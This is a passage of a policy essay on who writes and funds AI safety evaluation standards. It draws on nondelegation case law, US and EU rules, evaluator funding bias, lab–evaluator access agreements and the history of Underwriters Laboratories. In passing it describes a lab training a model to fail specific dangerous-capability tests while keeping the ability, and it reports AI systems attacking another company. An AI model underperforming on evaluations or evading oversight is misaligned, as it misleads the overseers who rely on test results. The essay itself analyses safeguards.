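Lawsuits over horse racing rules have tested how much authority a public body needs over a private rule-writer. In 2020 Congress authorized a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write national rules on doping and track safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute, even if it thought the rule was bad policy. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that this gave the FTC too little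 control. Within weeks, Congress let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. The Sixth Circuit upheld the amended law in 2023, and the Fifth Circuit upheld its rule-making provisions in 2024.

The courts disagreed about enforcement. The Fifth Circuit objected that the Authority could investigate people, search premises and impose sanctions, while the FTC became involved only afterwards. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits thought the FTC had enough control, since it could reconsider a sanction from scratch and write rules limiting how the Authority operated.

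The D.C. Circuit faced a similar timing problem in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024). The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that polices stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA wanted to expel Alpine, a member firm, in an expedited proceeding. Most brokers can't do business without belonging to FINRA, so expulsion could have put Alpine out of business before the SEC reviewed the case. The court barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out. The order was preliminary and left the rest of FINRA's disciplinary system in place.

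The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telecoms companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service. A private company administers the fund and makes the financial projections behind each quarter's charge. The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its projections before they take effect, and the company must follow the FCC's rules. The Fifth Circuit had objected that the FCC approved the projections almost automatically, but the majority found the FCC's legal control sufficient. Justice Jackson, who joined the majority, doubted that private nondelegation is a separate doctrine.

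Three days later, the Court set aside the Fifth and Eighth Circuits' horse-racing judgments and told both courts to reconsider the cases in light of *Consumers' Research*. It did not decide whether the Authority's enforcement powers are valid.

Under the working rule that follows from these cases, a private body may draft rules, calculate figures and recommend decisions if a government agency can change or reject its work on the merits. The agency must also be able to act before the private decision causes harm that later review can't undo. The first condition is well settled, but the second is less so because it depends largely on *Alpine* and on a disagreement among the appeals courts.

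The rule leaves plenty of room for industry AI standards. An association could write a cyber test and propose a pass mark, and the Commerce Department could adopt both after its own review. A legal problem would arise if the association could block a release by itself. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a frontier AI standards body modelled on FINRA. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, labs would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of deploying them in the United States. While the scheme was voluntary, the body would use no government power, so the doctrine wouldn't apply. Once it became compulsory, a lab refused permission to release a model could cite *Alpine*, since a delay of several months might use up most of the model's commercial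 life.

The constitutional test is also easier to pass than a sensible policy test would be. *Consumers' Research* suggests that an agency's legal authority over the private body matters more than how often the agency uses it. An agency could satisfy a court because it has every power it needs, even if it has no one able to rerun the cyber test and depends completely on the labs.

### What state AI laws require

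No US frontier AI law yet requires a particular private evaluation standard. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

The California Legislature's *SB 53*, signed in September 2025, is the oldest of the three. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. The bill requires each company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including its approach to "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". An analysis by the California Assembly notes that the bill prescribes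 no particular standards. Companies only have to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

SB 53 can make an industry standard binding on a lab that chooses to adopt it, even though the law seems to belong at the bottom of the ranking. A lab that fails to follow its own framework violates the law, which allows penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. If a lab writes in its framework that it will use the Frontier Model Forum's testing practices, California can hold it to them. The lab can later change the framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

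"Industry-consensus" is also a much looser phrase than "voluntary consensus". SB 53 doesn't define the term or mention balance, appeals or outside participation. An agreement among six labs could well qualify, and the law would place it alongside national and international standards that took years of open drafting.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends the general approach. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies then check their claims. The disclosures should also help legislators write better rules later. This is a reasonable way to start when nobody knows which tests work. But it depends on the government's checks, and the paper concedes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

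### Private verifiers with state approval

Several states are considering using private verifiers to check AI companies. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a model in which a company could choose to have an independent verification organisation certify that it meets a heightened standard of care, in exchange for some protection from liability. The value of this safe harbour to the public would depend heavily on the standard the verifier applied.

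California's SB 813 stalled in 2025, but the legislature passed a later version, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. The state would designate auditors with proven expertise. In GovBuddy's *SB 813*, the audit covers the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. A California Assembly committee analysis describes a broader version, which also includes assessments against an "advanced safety standard" and sets up a state commission on AI standards and safety. The broader version creates more demand for evaluation standards, giving the industry more reason to write them.

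Other states have moved more cautiously. A Virginia law signed in April, welcomed by SB 813's sponsor, Fathom (2026), only orders a study of the idea. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot in which, according to Fathom, verifiers would check products against safety standards set by the state. Bills in Minnesota and Ohio would require verifiers to hold a licence. The Ohio bill would also make applicants disclose their funding sources and their policies for staying independent (Ohio Legislature).

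Under Connecticut's design, the state controls the standard and private firms only check compliance. If a state licenses verifiers but lets them choose their own standards, competition may weaken the tests, because labs would have a reason to hire the verifier with the easiest one.

### The federal proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress in early December 2026, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

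The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original version in July with four co-sponsors (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Trahan has since revised it, so far without Obernolte's formal support. The bill relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. Without a federal standard to test against, verifiers would probably turn to methods from the labs or from competing verifiers.

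Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he announced on 3 December, also uses independent verifiers but requires approval before a company can release an advanced model. This requirement fits the nondelegation rule fairly well if the regulator makes its own decision after reading the verifier's report, but it would fit less well if a private verifier's refusal automatically stopped a release.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, gives private bodies the smallest role. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external use, and models would have to meet standards that the government sets. Most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem.

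In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups urged Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). An agency could satisfy a statute in those words by incorporating a document that AI labs had mostly written, since under the 1995 Act it should normally look first for a suitable consensus standard. If Congress wanted public officials to choose the test conditions themselves, it would have to say so, or at least require the agency to publish its own reasons for each important number in the standard.

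The executive branch is also creating demand for outside testing without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's superintelligence task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### The European alternative

The European Union relies on private standards more openly than the United States does. Under Regulation 1025/2012, the European Commission can ask one of three recognised private organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to write a standard that supports a law. The Commission checks the result against its request and then cites it in the EU's *Official Journal*, after which it is a harmonised standard. National governments and the European Parliament can object to a standard they think inadequate, and the Commission can withdraw or restrict the citation.

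Under Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system or general-purpose model that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A company may use another method, but then it has to show that the method is good enough to meet those requirements. Few companies want that burden, so a harmonised standard often works almost like a binding rule.

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on topics including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, due by the end of April 2025. Their joint committee, JTC 21, missed the deadline. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to exceptional measures that let them publish delayed standards after a successful first vote, without the usual final vote. This saves months but removes a stage at which national members could have stopped a bad text.

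The AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, largely because companies had no standards to follow. For uses such as hiring and credit scoring, the new date would be December 2027 at the latest. When a law depends on standards from a private committee, delays by the committee can become a reason to postpone the law, so companies that would rather not comply yet have little reason to hurry the work. As a partial remedy, Article 41 lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or produce inadequate standards.

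JTC 21's work would in any case do little for the cyberattack test, because the Commission's 2023 request concerned high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of general-purpose models can instead rely on a code of practice, published in July 2025, which independent experts drafted with input from companies, researchers and civil society groups. The code can help a company demonstrate compliance, but only a harmonised standard creates the presumption of conformity.

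European courts have also had to decide whether a privately written standard is law. *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016) began when the floors and ceilings of a Dublin youth centre cracked because the stone under it contained pyrite. The builder sued the supplier, and an Irish court asked the EU's Court of Justice to interpret the harmonised standard for such stone. The Court agreed, holding that the standard was part of EU law even though a private body had written it. As in the American cases, public control over the private drafters was central, since the Commission had requested the standard, supervised the work and published the reference.

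Public.Resource.Org used that ruling to demand free access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused because of copyright. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled for Public.Resource.Org, holding that there was an overriding public interest in letting people read harmonised standards because they are part of EU law. The ruling requires the Commission to disclose the standards on request, whereas the D.C. Circuit had only allowed a non-profit to post its own copies. A harmonised standard for testing AI models would face the same demand, so its drafters would need to keep any secret test questions out of the document from the start.

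## How industry funding affects what tests report

A regulator that adopts an industry's test usually relies on someone else to run it, and in many markets the company being tested pays the tester. This payment can affect the result in several ways, most of which don't involve falsifying a number. The table shows how they apply to the cyberattack test.

| Channel | How it could soften the result |
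|---|---|
| Choice of what to test | Labs pay for tests of chemistry knowledge, and nobody pays for one on network attacks |
| Choice of tester | A lab hires the evaluator known for stopping after five hours |
| Access to the system | A lab provides the model without the tools that make it a better attacker |
| Control over publication | A lab releases its good scores and withholds the others |
| Hope of repeat business | An evaluator words a bad result gently to keep the client |

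Removing one form of industry influence can leave others in place. An evaluator that refuses a lab's money, for example, may still need the lab's permission to access the model.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on paid testers comes from Indian factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, heavily polluting plants had been required to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The rules looked strict: auditors needed a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little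 as 10,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000.

The experiment covered 473 plants, about half of them chosen at random for a new system. The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom they paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. The other plants kept choosing their own auditors and reported paying about 24,000 on average. Engineering colleges that never audited plants of this class made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings under the new system. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

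Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often only just within it. The new system made such false reports 80% less likely. The improvement held within individual audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time, so better auditors can't explain it. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties.

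The experiment can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because the researchers introduced the parts together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant could secretly pay an assigned auditor if nobody re-checked the audits, and a reputation for leniency would still win auditors business if they weren't assigned at random. The researchers have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonuses helped in their own right. The money in the pool was raised for the study, so the experiment didn't test a pool financed by the plants.

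The legal limits stayed the same throughout, so this evidence is about how testers apply a standard and doesn't show whether companies that pay for the writing of a standard get a more lenient one. It suggests that people who write standards should be careful with pass marks, because with a sharp limit, a lenient tester knows exactly what number to report. Requiring testers to publish the full record of each run would make a convenient number harder to invent.

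### Drug trials and credit ratings

Evidence from medical research is closer to the case of standards writing, because a company that sponsors a trial often helps design it. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors. The review was done for Cochrane, an organisation that synthesises medical evidence. According to The Medical Republic's *More reasons to question drug-funded research*, industry-funded studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results on whether a treatment worked, and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. The two groups showed no apparent difference in how they reported harms. In the six papers that examined whether studies' conclusions matched their results, the two matched less often in the sponsored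 studies.

Lundh and colleagues conclude that the standard checks for bias, such as whether patients were randomly assigned to treatments, don't explain the difference. A trial can do well on these checks and still compare a new drug with too small a dose of the old one, or measure the outcome on which the new drug looks best. Time limits and token budgets in AI tests are similar choices, and a tester could honestly follow a badly chosen protocol.

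The comparison has limits. Companies may sponsor trials of drugs they already expect to work, so some of the difference may reflect better drugs. Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* also notes that the reviewers couldn't pool the 19 papers on the size of treatment effects. The review is therefore better evidence about how often sponsored studies come out favourably than about how much they exaggerate. A trial sponsor can also design a study around its own product, whereas a committee of AI labs has to agree on a test for all of them.

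Credit ratings provide evidence on how the prospect of repeat business affects testers. Strobl and Xia (2011), as summarised by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the first agency plausibly had more business to lose. This fits the worry that testers go easy on valuable clients, although those clients may differ from other companies in other ways too. Rating agencies also write the methods they apply, so comparing final ratings can't show whether any leniency comes from the methods or from how they are applied.

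### Who paid for FrontierMath

AI has already had a dispute over undisclosed funding. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, announced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished, very difficult mathematics problems. The leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%. The first versions of the FrontierMath paper didn't mention OpenAI's support, but a revision dated the same day as the o3 announcement acknowledged it.

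Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, said that Epoch AI's contract had barred it from disclosing this role until around the o3 launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch AI later reported that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch AI would withhold the solutions to about 50 of them so that it could check scores independently.

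Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. This result doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the answers. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different subset of problems, and the released model differed from the version tested in December. The main problem was that for six weeks readers had no reason to ask who had paid for the test, and when they did ask, they had little more than a verbal promise to rely on.

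A lab wants a high score on a mathematics test but may prefer a low one on a test of dangerous capabilities. Advance access to the questions could help it get a low score too, because the lab could train its model to refuse those particular tasks while the model remained able to do similar ones. Withholding only the solutions would do little to prevent this.

### Picking the best score at Chatbot Arena

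Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking of AI models, shows how control over publication can distort a ranking even when every vote is genuine. Users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on about two million of these contests, involving 243 models, and found that a few large developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

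The advantage is partly statistical. If 27 equally good models had scores that differed only by chance, the highest would on average be about two standard deviations above their true level. New votes after release would gradually correct for that luck, but not for a developer using private tests to learn what Arena voters like, since a version tuned to their taste would keep winning votes. In one of the study's experiments, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

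Chatbot Arena's operators rejected the charge of unfairness and said the paper contained factual errors. They argued that developers aren't treated unfairly when others choose to submit more models, and that there is little sense in listing scores for models the public can't use. The second point is reasonable for a consumer ranking, but a regulator would want to know how many attempts came before a passing score. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Cohere's complaint that its own model got too few contests led to the study. They therefore had a stake in the result, but that doesn't refute the finding that Meta submitted 27 versions.

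The study doesn't show that anyone paid for special treatment. Large developers can matter to an evaluator without paying it, because people visit a ranking to see the best-known models.

### The outside-evaluator agreements of 2026

METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, is an example of how the terms of outside testing have changed. It tested GPT-4 and an early Claude model under confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. After a joint exercise with AI companies in early 2026, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but the companies approved which non-public information it could include.

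In September 2026, after the disclosure that OpenAI's systems had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators much deeper access. Anthropic's programme began first. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, while Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. METR goes further, taking no money from AI companies or donations from frontier lab employees, although it accepts large amounts of free model use.

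METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion on automated AI research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The May criticism evidently didn't end the relationship, since Anthropic gave METR deeper access afterward.

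Readers still have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which is an improvement on the earlier confidentiality agreements.

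On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. Transluce receives no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access during the six-week pilot. It can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can report which access requests OpenAI refused, and its unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

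Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms governing what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

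Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the access OpenAI gives outside assessors falls well short of what employees have. Assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo has to involve the company before talking substantively with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet.

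These early agreements have more influence than their size suggests, since a future standard may well copy them. The labs also have a say in what assessors examine. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published four areas for assessment and seven principles, including time to fix problems before publication. A short delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but less sense for a finding that the company's safety argument is weak.

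Redactions can also hinder standard-writing. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that safety standards can't develop out of opaque judgement. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. If outsiders see only an evaluator's conclusion, they can't improve the evaluator's method or turn it into a protocol for others to use.

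### Paying for tests without steering them

Defenders of industry funding usually argue that only the labs have enough money and only they can provide access. The argument about money is weaker, because evaluators have other sources of funding. According to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*, METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026, none of which had to come from an AI company. Taxpayers fund the AI Security Institute. However, philanthropy may not last, and it would be odd for donors and taxpayers to cover the whole cost of checking some of the world's richest companies. Payment by the tested company needn't ruin a test, as manufacturers have long paid Underwriters Laboratories to test their products.

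Access is a harder problem, because even an unpaid evaluator may hope for more of it, as an auditor hopes for another contract. Transluce, for instance, expects a broader assessment of OpenAI in early 2027, with the details still to be agreed. But a lab can provide access without choosing the evaluator or editing the report. A law or a government contract could require labs to provide access, so that an evaluator wouldn't lose it by publishing unfavorable results.

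The Gujarat results support paying evaluators from a pool, with a flat fee set in advance and high enough to cover thorough work. AI companies could finance the pool through a levy, as long as someone else controlled it. Pooling fees wouldn't make evaluators independent if the labs controlled the money, as they do at the Frontier Model Forum, or if SAFA's members controlled its budget.

Someone other than the lab should also assign the evaluator. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and AI has far fewer organisations that can run a serious cyber test, so random assignment might mean choosing between two or three. Re-checks would then matter more. A government institute could repeat a random sample of tests on the same version of the model, with the same token budget, and evaluators whose results were confirmed could earn a bonus. A difference between two scores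 wouldn't prove dishonesty, because AI results vary from run to run and one team may be better at eliciting the model's capabilities. Still, evaluators would have a reason to try harder if they knew a stronger team might repeat the test.

Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and cap the number of versions a developer can test at once. Publishing every result from tests of dangerous capabilities could help attackers, so the evaluator could instead register each test with a regulator beforehand, then send the regulator every result and an unredacted report. The lab could still ask to keep trade secrets out of the public version, but it couldn't hide a failed attempt from the regulators deciding whether to rely on the test.

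None of these studies tested ways of paying the people who write a standard, so the case for funding them differently rests on analogy. The drug trials suggest that the design stage should be protected at least as much as the testing stage. A levy could also pay academics and independent testers for their time on drafting groups, and cover the computing they need to check the labs' proposals. They should know who is paying before they start work, unlike some of FrontierMath's contributors.

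## How UL became independent of the companies it tests

Manufacturers have paid Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to test their products for more than a century, and American inspectors, retailers and insurers still accept its mark as evidence that a lamp or a smoke alarm is safe. UL earned that trust through changes in who paid it, governed it and checked its work. Much of the record comes from UL itself. Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016) is an authorised history, and UL also held the copyright in Brearley's *A Symbol of Safety* (1923). Both are more useful for dates and arrangements than for judging UL's integrity.

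### The insurers' laboratory

In the early 1890s William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, inspected wiring for Boston's fire insurers. He proposed that they test electrical equipment before it went on sale, but they turned him down. Chicago's insurers had to decide whether to cover the 1893 World's Fair, where builders had run miles of wiring close to walls of jute and plaster. They hired Merrill to inspect the wiring and agreed to insure the fair partly because of what he reported.

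In 1894 Merrill opened a testing bureau above a Chicago fire-patrol station with $350 of equipment, according to UL Research Institutes' *129 Years*. Fire insurers and some electrical manufacturers backed it. In his first report, Merrill accepted a manufacturer's claim that its asbestos paper was fireproof but rejected its claim that the paper was non-absorbent.

An insurer has a good reason to want a strict test, because it must pay the claims if a laboratory passes a dangerous socket and the manufacturer sells it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a wider pattern in which American insurers have founded and funded laboratories since the late nineteenth century to protect both cities and their own profits.

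But an insurer can also be too strict, since it gains little when a useful new product reaches the market. According to an article in IAEI Magazine, a publication for electrical inspectors, the fire insurers' inspectors had favored prohibition so strongly that the electrical trade saw them as an obstacle to progress.

Insurers also have little reason to worry about harms they don't cover. UL's authorised history acknowledges that UL's early work helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. Asbestos slowed fires and saved lives, but inhaling it later proved deadly, and fire insurance didn't cover lung disease.

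### Fees, labels and factory visits

The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national association, soon began contributing to the laboratory, which Merrill incorporated in 1901. In a 1912 address reproduced in Building Code Resource Library's *Fire Protection History Part 49.00*, the Board's president said that the insurers had paid for the buildings and equipment and took no rent or dividends. Manufacturers paid roughly what it cost to test their own products, and UL did the work "not for profit". UL therefore had no owner who could make money by attracting more customers with easier tests.

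UL separated financially from the Board in 1917. Legal disputes over wire, fire hose and acetylene equipment had made the insurers nervous, and one of their officials wrote to Merrill about the need to keep the Board out of such cases. Merrill also wanted distance, because some outsiders thought UL served the insurers' agenda and because he objected to press notices that exaggerated the Board's contribution.

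The separation made UL more independent of the insurers but left it dependent on fees from the companies it tested. Its main financial safeguard was to charge manufacturers whether or not their products passed. This removes the financial reward for passing a particular product, though a tester may still want the manufacturer's future business. In 1916 only about half of the products passed, and UL refused to act as a consultant to the manufacturers of those that failed.

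Merrill had introduced the UL label in 1906, partly in response to the Iroquois Theatre fire, which killed 602 people in Chicago in 1903. The theatre's extinguishers were useless. In a later speech quoted in UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire*, Merrill described them as ten cents' worth of baking soda in a five-cent tube, sold for $3. A laboratory report covered only a sample, so a theatre owner needed a label on each unit, backed by factory checks, to know whether the extinguisher on the wall was the same product.

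UL sent inspectors, with a handbook written for each product, to compare the goods coming off the production line with the sample it had tested. This made it harder for a manufacturer to submit a carefully built sample and then sell something cheaper. After a review in the late 1960s, UL increased follow-up visits from one to four a year. In 1977 it made 254,000 unannounced factory inspections and issued two billion marks, or about 8,000 per inspection.

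In 1912 government investigators found evidence of price fixing by the Wire Inspection Bureau, and some of its members fled the country to avoid prosecution. Merrill agreed to have UL take over the Bureau's inspections and quality testing.

### Outsiders on the councils and the board

In December 1910 UL's board created a council of outside experts, which soon split into councils for fire, electrical and casualty hazards. The councils reviewed the engineers' findings and could refuse to approve them. Members weren't supposed to have personal or business conflicts of interest, but many were prominent insurance underwriters. Insurers therefore kept some influence over the results after 1917, by which time manufacturers' fees had replaced their funding. UL's chairman from 1921 to 1938 was a manager at the Hartford Fire Insurance Company.

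This arrangement may be the most useful part of UL's early history for AI. It suggests that the people who would bear the losses from a lenient test can help keep it strict without funding the tester, as long as they have real power over the tester's findings.

UL had to broaden its governance when consumer advocates began to question private safety systems. In 1967 the federal government set up a National Commission on Product Safety, partly to judge how well voluntary industry efforts worked. The following year UL opened its membership to consumer representatives, government bodies, safety experts and public utilities. It also limited any one interest to a third of the seats on its board of trustees. The timing suggests that the threat of federal regulation was a major reason for these changes.

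Even with these reforms, UL had trouble finding enough consumer representatives. In the mid-1970s the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency for household products, asked UL to draft a mandatory safety standard for televisions. UL struggled to recruit consumer volunteers, spent 7,000 engineering hours on the project, and concluded that no mandatory standard was needed. That conclusion may well have been right, but UL had an interest in reaching it because it sold voluntary certification.

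UL's engineers had long consulted outside experts when writing standards, but sometimes only after settling much of the text. In the late 1990s UL introduced Standards Technical Panels, which involved manufacturers, users, officials and others from the start. The panels now serve as the consensus bodies for UL's American National Standards, so ANSI's balance rules apply to their votes.

### How the UL mark acquired legal force

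UL's mark gained legal force because officials chose to rely on it, though UL has never been a regulator. Under a 1914 agreement with the National Board of Fire Underwriters and the National Fire Protection Association, UL alone decided whether devices were technically suitable. The Association used UL's test results in its codes. Cities and states adopted codes of this kind, and local inspectors looked for the mark. By 1955 European manufacturers had trouble selling in the United States without it, and a UL vice president toured Europe at the US government's request to help them get it.

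Federal rules then gave UL an advantage over its competitors. In the early 1970s the new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) accepted electrical equipment for workplaces if a "Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory" had approved it. It named UL and Factory Mutual (a laboratory tied to industrial insurers) as examples but gave other laboratories no workable way to qualify.

MET Laboratories, a small company in Baltimore, spent two decades trying to change this. Compliance Engineering's *Lenny and Goliath* (1995), an account sympathetic to MET, describes how MET applied for recognition in 1974 and sued OSHA in 1982. OSHA settled, and in 1984 it admitted that its rules had created a "duopoly", but it then missed its deadline for new rules. MET sued again in 1987, and an exasperated judge gave OSHA 120 days to issue them.

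The resulting rule, published in the Federal Register (1988), removed the two laboratories' names from 23 provisions. To gain recognition, a laboratory now had to show that it:

- could test the equipment in question
- had controls to make sure that products met the standard, including factory inspections where needed
- was independent of manufacturers, suppliers and vendors
- could produce credible reports and handle complaints

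OSHA recognises each laboratory only for particular test standards and sites. In 1989, MET became the first laboratory recognised under the new rules. By January 2020 there were 19 recognised laboratories, according to Intertek's *Testing and Certification in North America* (2020).

OSHA also had to decide how much of the testing a manufacturer could do itself. UL ran programmes that let clients generate some of their own test data, and an OSHA auditor wrote in an internal memo that these appeared to go beyond the agency's rules. UL had also kept a temporary recognition that exempted it from the reviews its rivals faced. MET sued for a third time in 1994, and the court told OSHA to finish its review of UL quickly.

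In March 1995 OSHA issued a new interpretation that let a manufacturer carry out tests as long as an unaffiliated laboratory kept final authority to approve the product. UL received full recognition that June. According to Compliance Engineering, OSHA changed the rule because UL couldn't comply with it and was too important to shut down, although nobody had shown that the programmes endangered anyone.

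An AI regulator would face a similar choice. A lab could run a cyberattack test on its own computers and send the results to an outside evaluator for approval. This would be cheaper and keep the model secure, but the evaluator might never learn that the lab had stopped a promising run early. If only one evaluator could handle the most advanced models, the regulator would also struggle to withdraw its recognition, however weak the evaluator's checks became.

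### Competition and the split

Because UL dominated the market for so long, manufacturers couldn't threaten to take their business to a more lenient laboratory, but they also had to put up with slow service and high prices. UL had no sales force until the late 1980s, and it still held at least 80% of the market for certifying electrical appliances in 1995. MET's victory gave manufacturers more choice, and Compliance Engineering reports that costs and waiting times fell.

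Competition also made UL more attentive to its clients. Between 2001 and 2004 a new president, Loring Knoblauch, cut 2,400 jobs and eventually hired 2,500 people. He added 400 customer-service agents, who largely separated the engineers from the companies whose products they tested. The authorised history describes the end of the engineers' long relationships with clients as a loss, but a tester who doesn't negotiate with the client may find it easier to fail the product.

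In 2011, UL's trustees approved a larger change, which moved testing, inspection and certification into a for-profit company and left research and standards with the non-profit parent. UL now consists of three organisations: UL Research Institutes, the non-profit parent; UL Standards & Engagement, a non-profit subsidiary that writes the standards; and UL Solutions, the for-profit company that sells the tests.

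Since the split, the business that sells tests no longer writes the standards, but the two sides remain financially connected. When UL Solutions listed on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024, UL Standards & Engagement sold the shares offered but kept control of the company, so the standards writer is also the testing company's largest shareholder. UL Solutions reported revenue of $3.05 billion and net income of $345 million for 2025, and increased its dividend.

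UL Standards & Engagement therefore benefits when UL Solutions sells more tests, and a new UL standard can create demand for them. Rival laboratories can test to the same standards, which weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it. The incentive probably encourages excessive testing more than lenient standards. But UL Solutions now also has outside shareholders who expect growth, and its clients can go elsewhere if its engineers are too demanding.

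### What UL's checks missed

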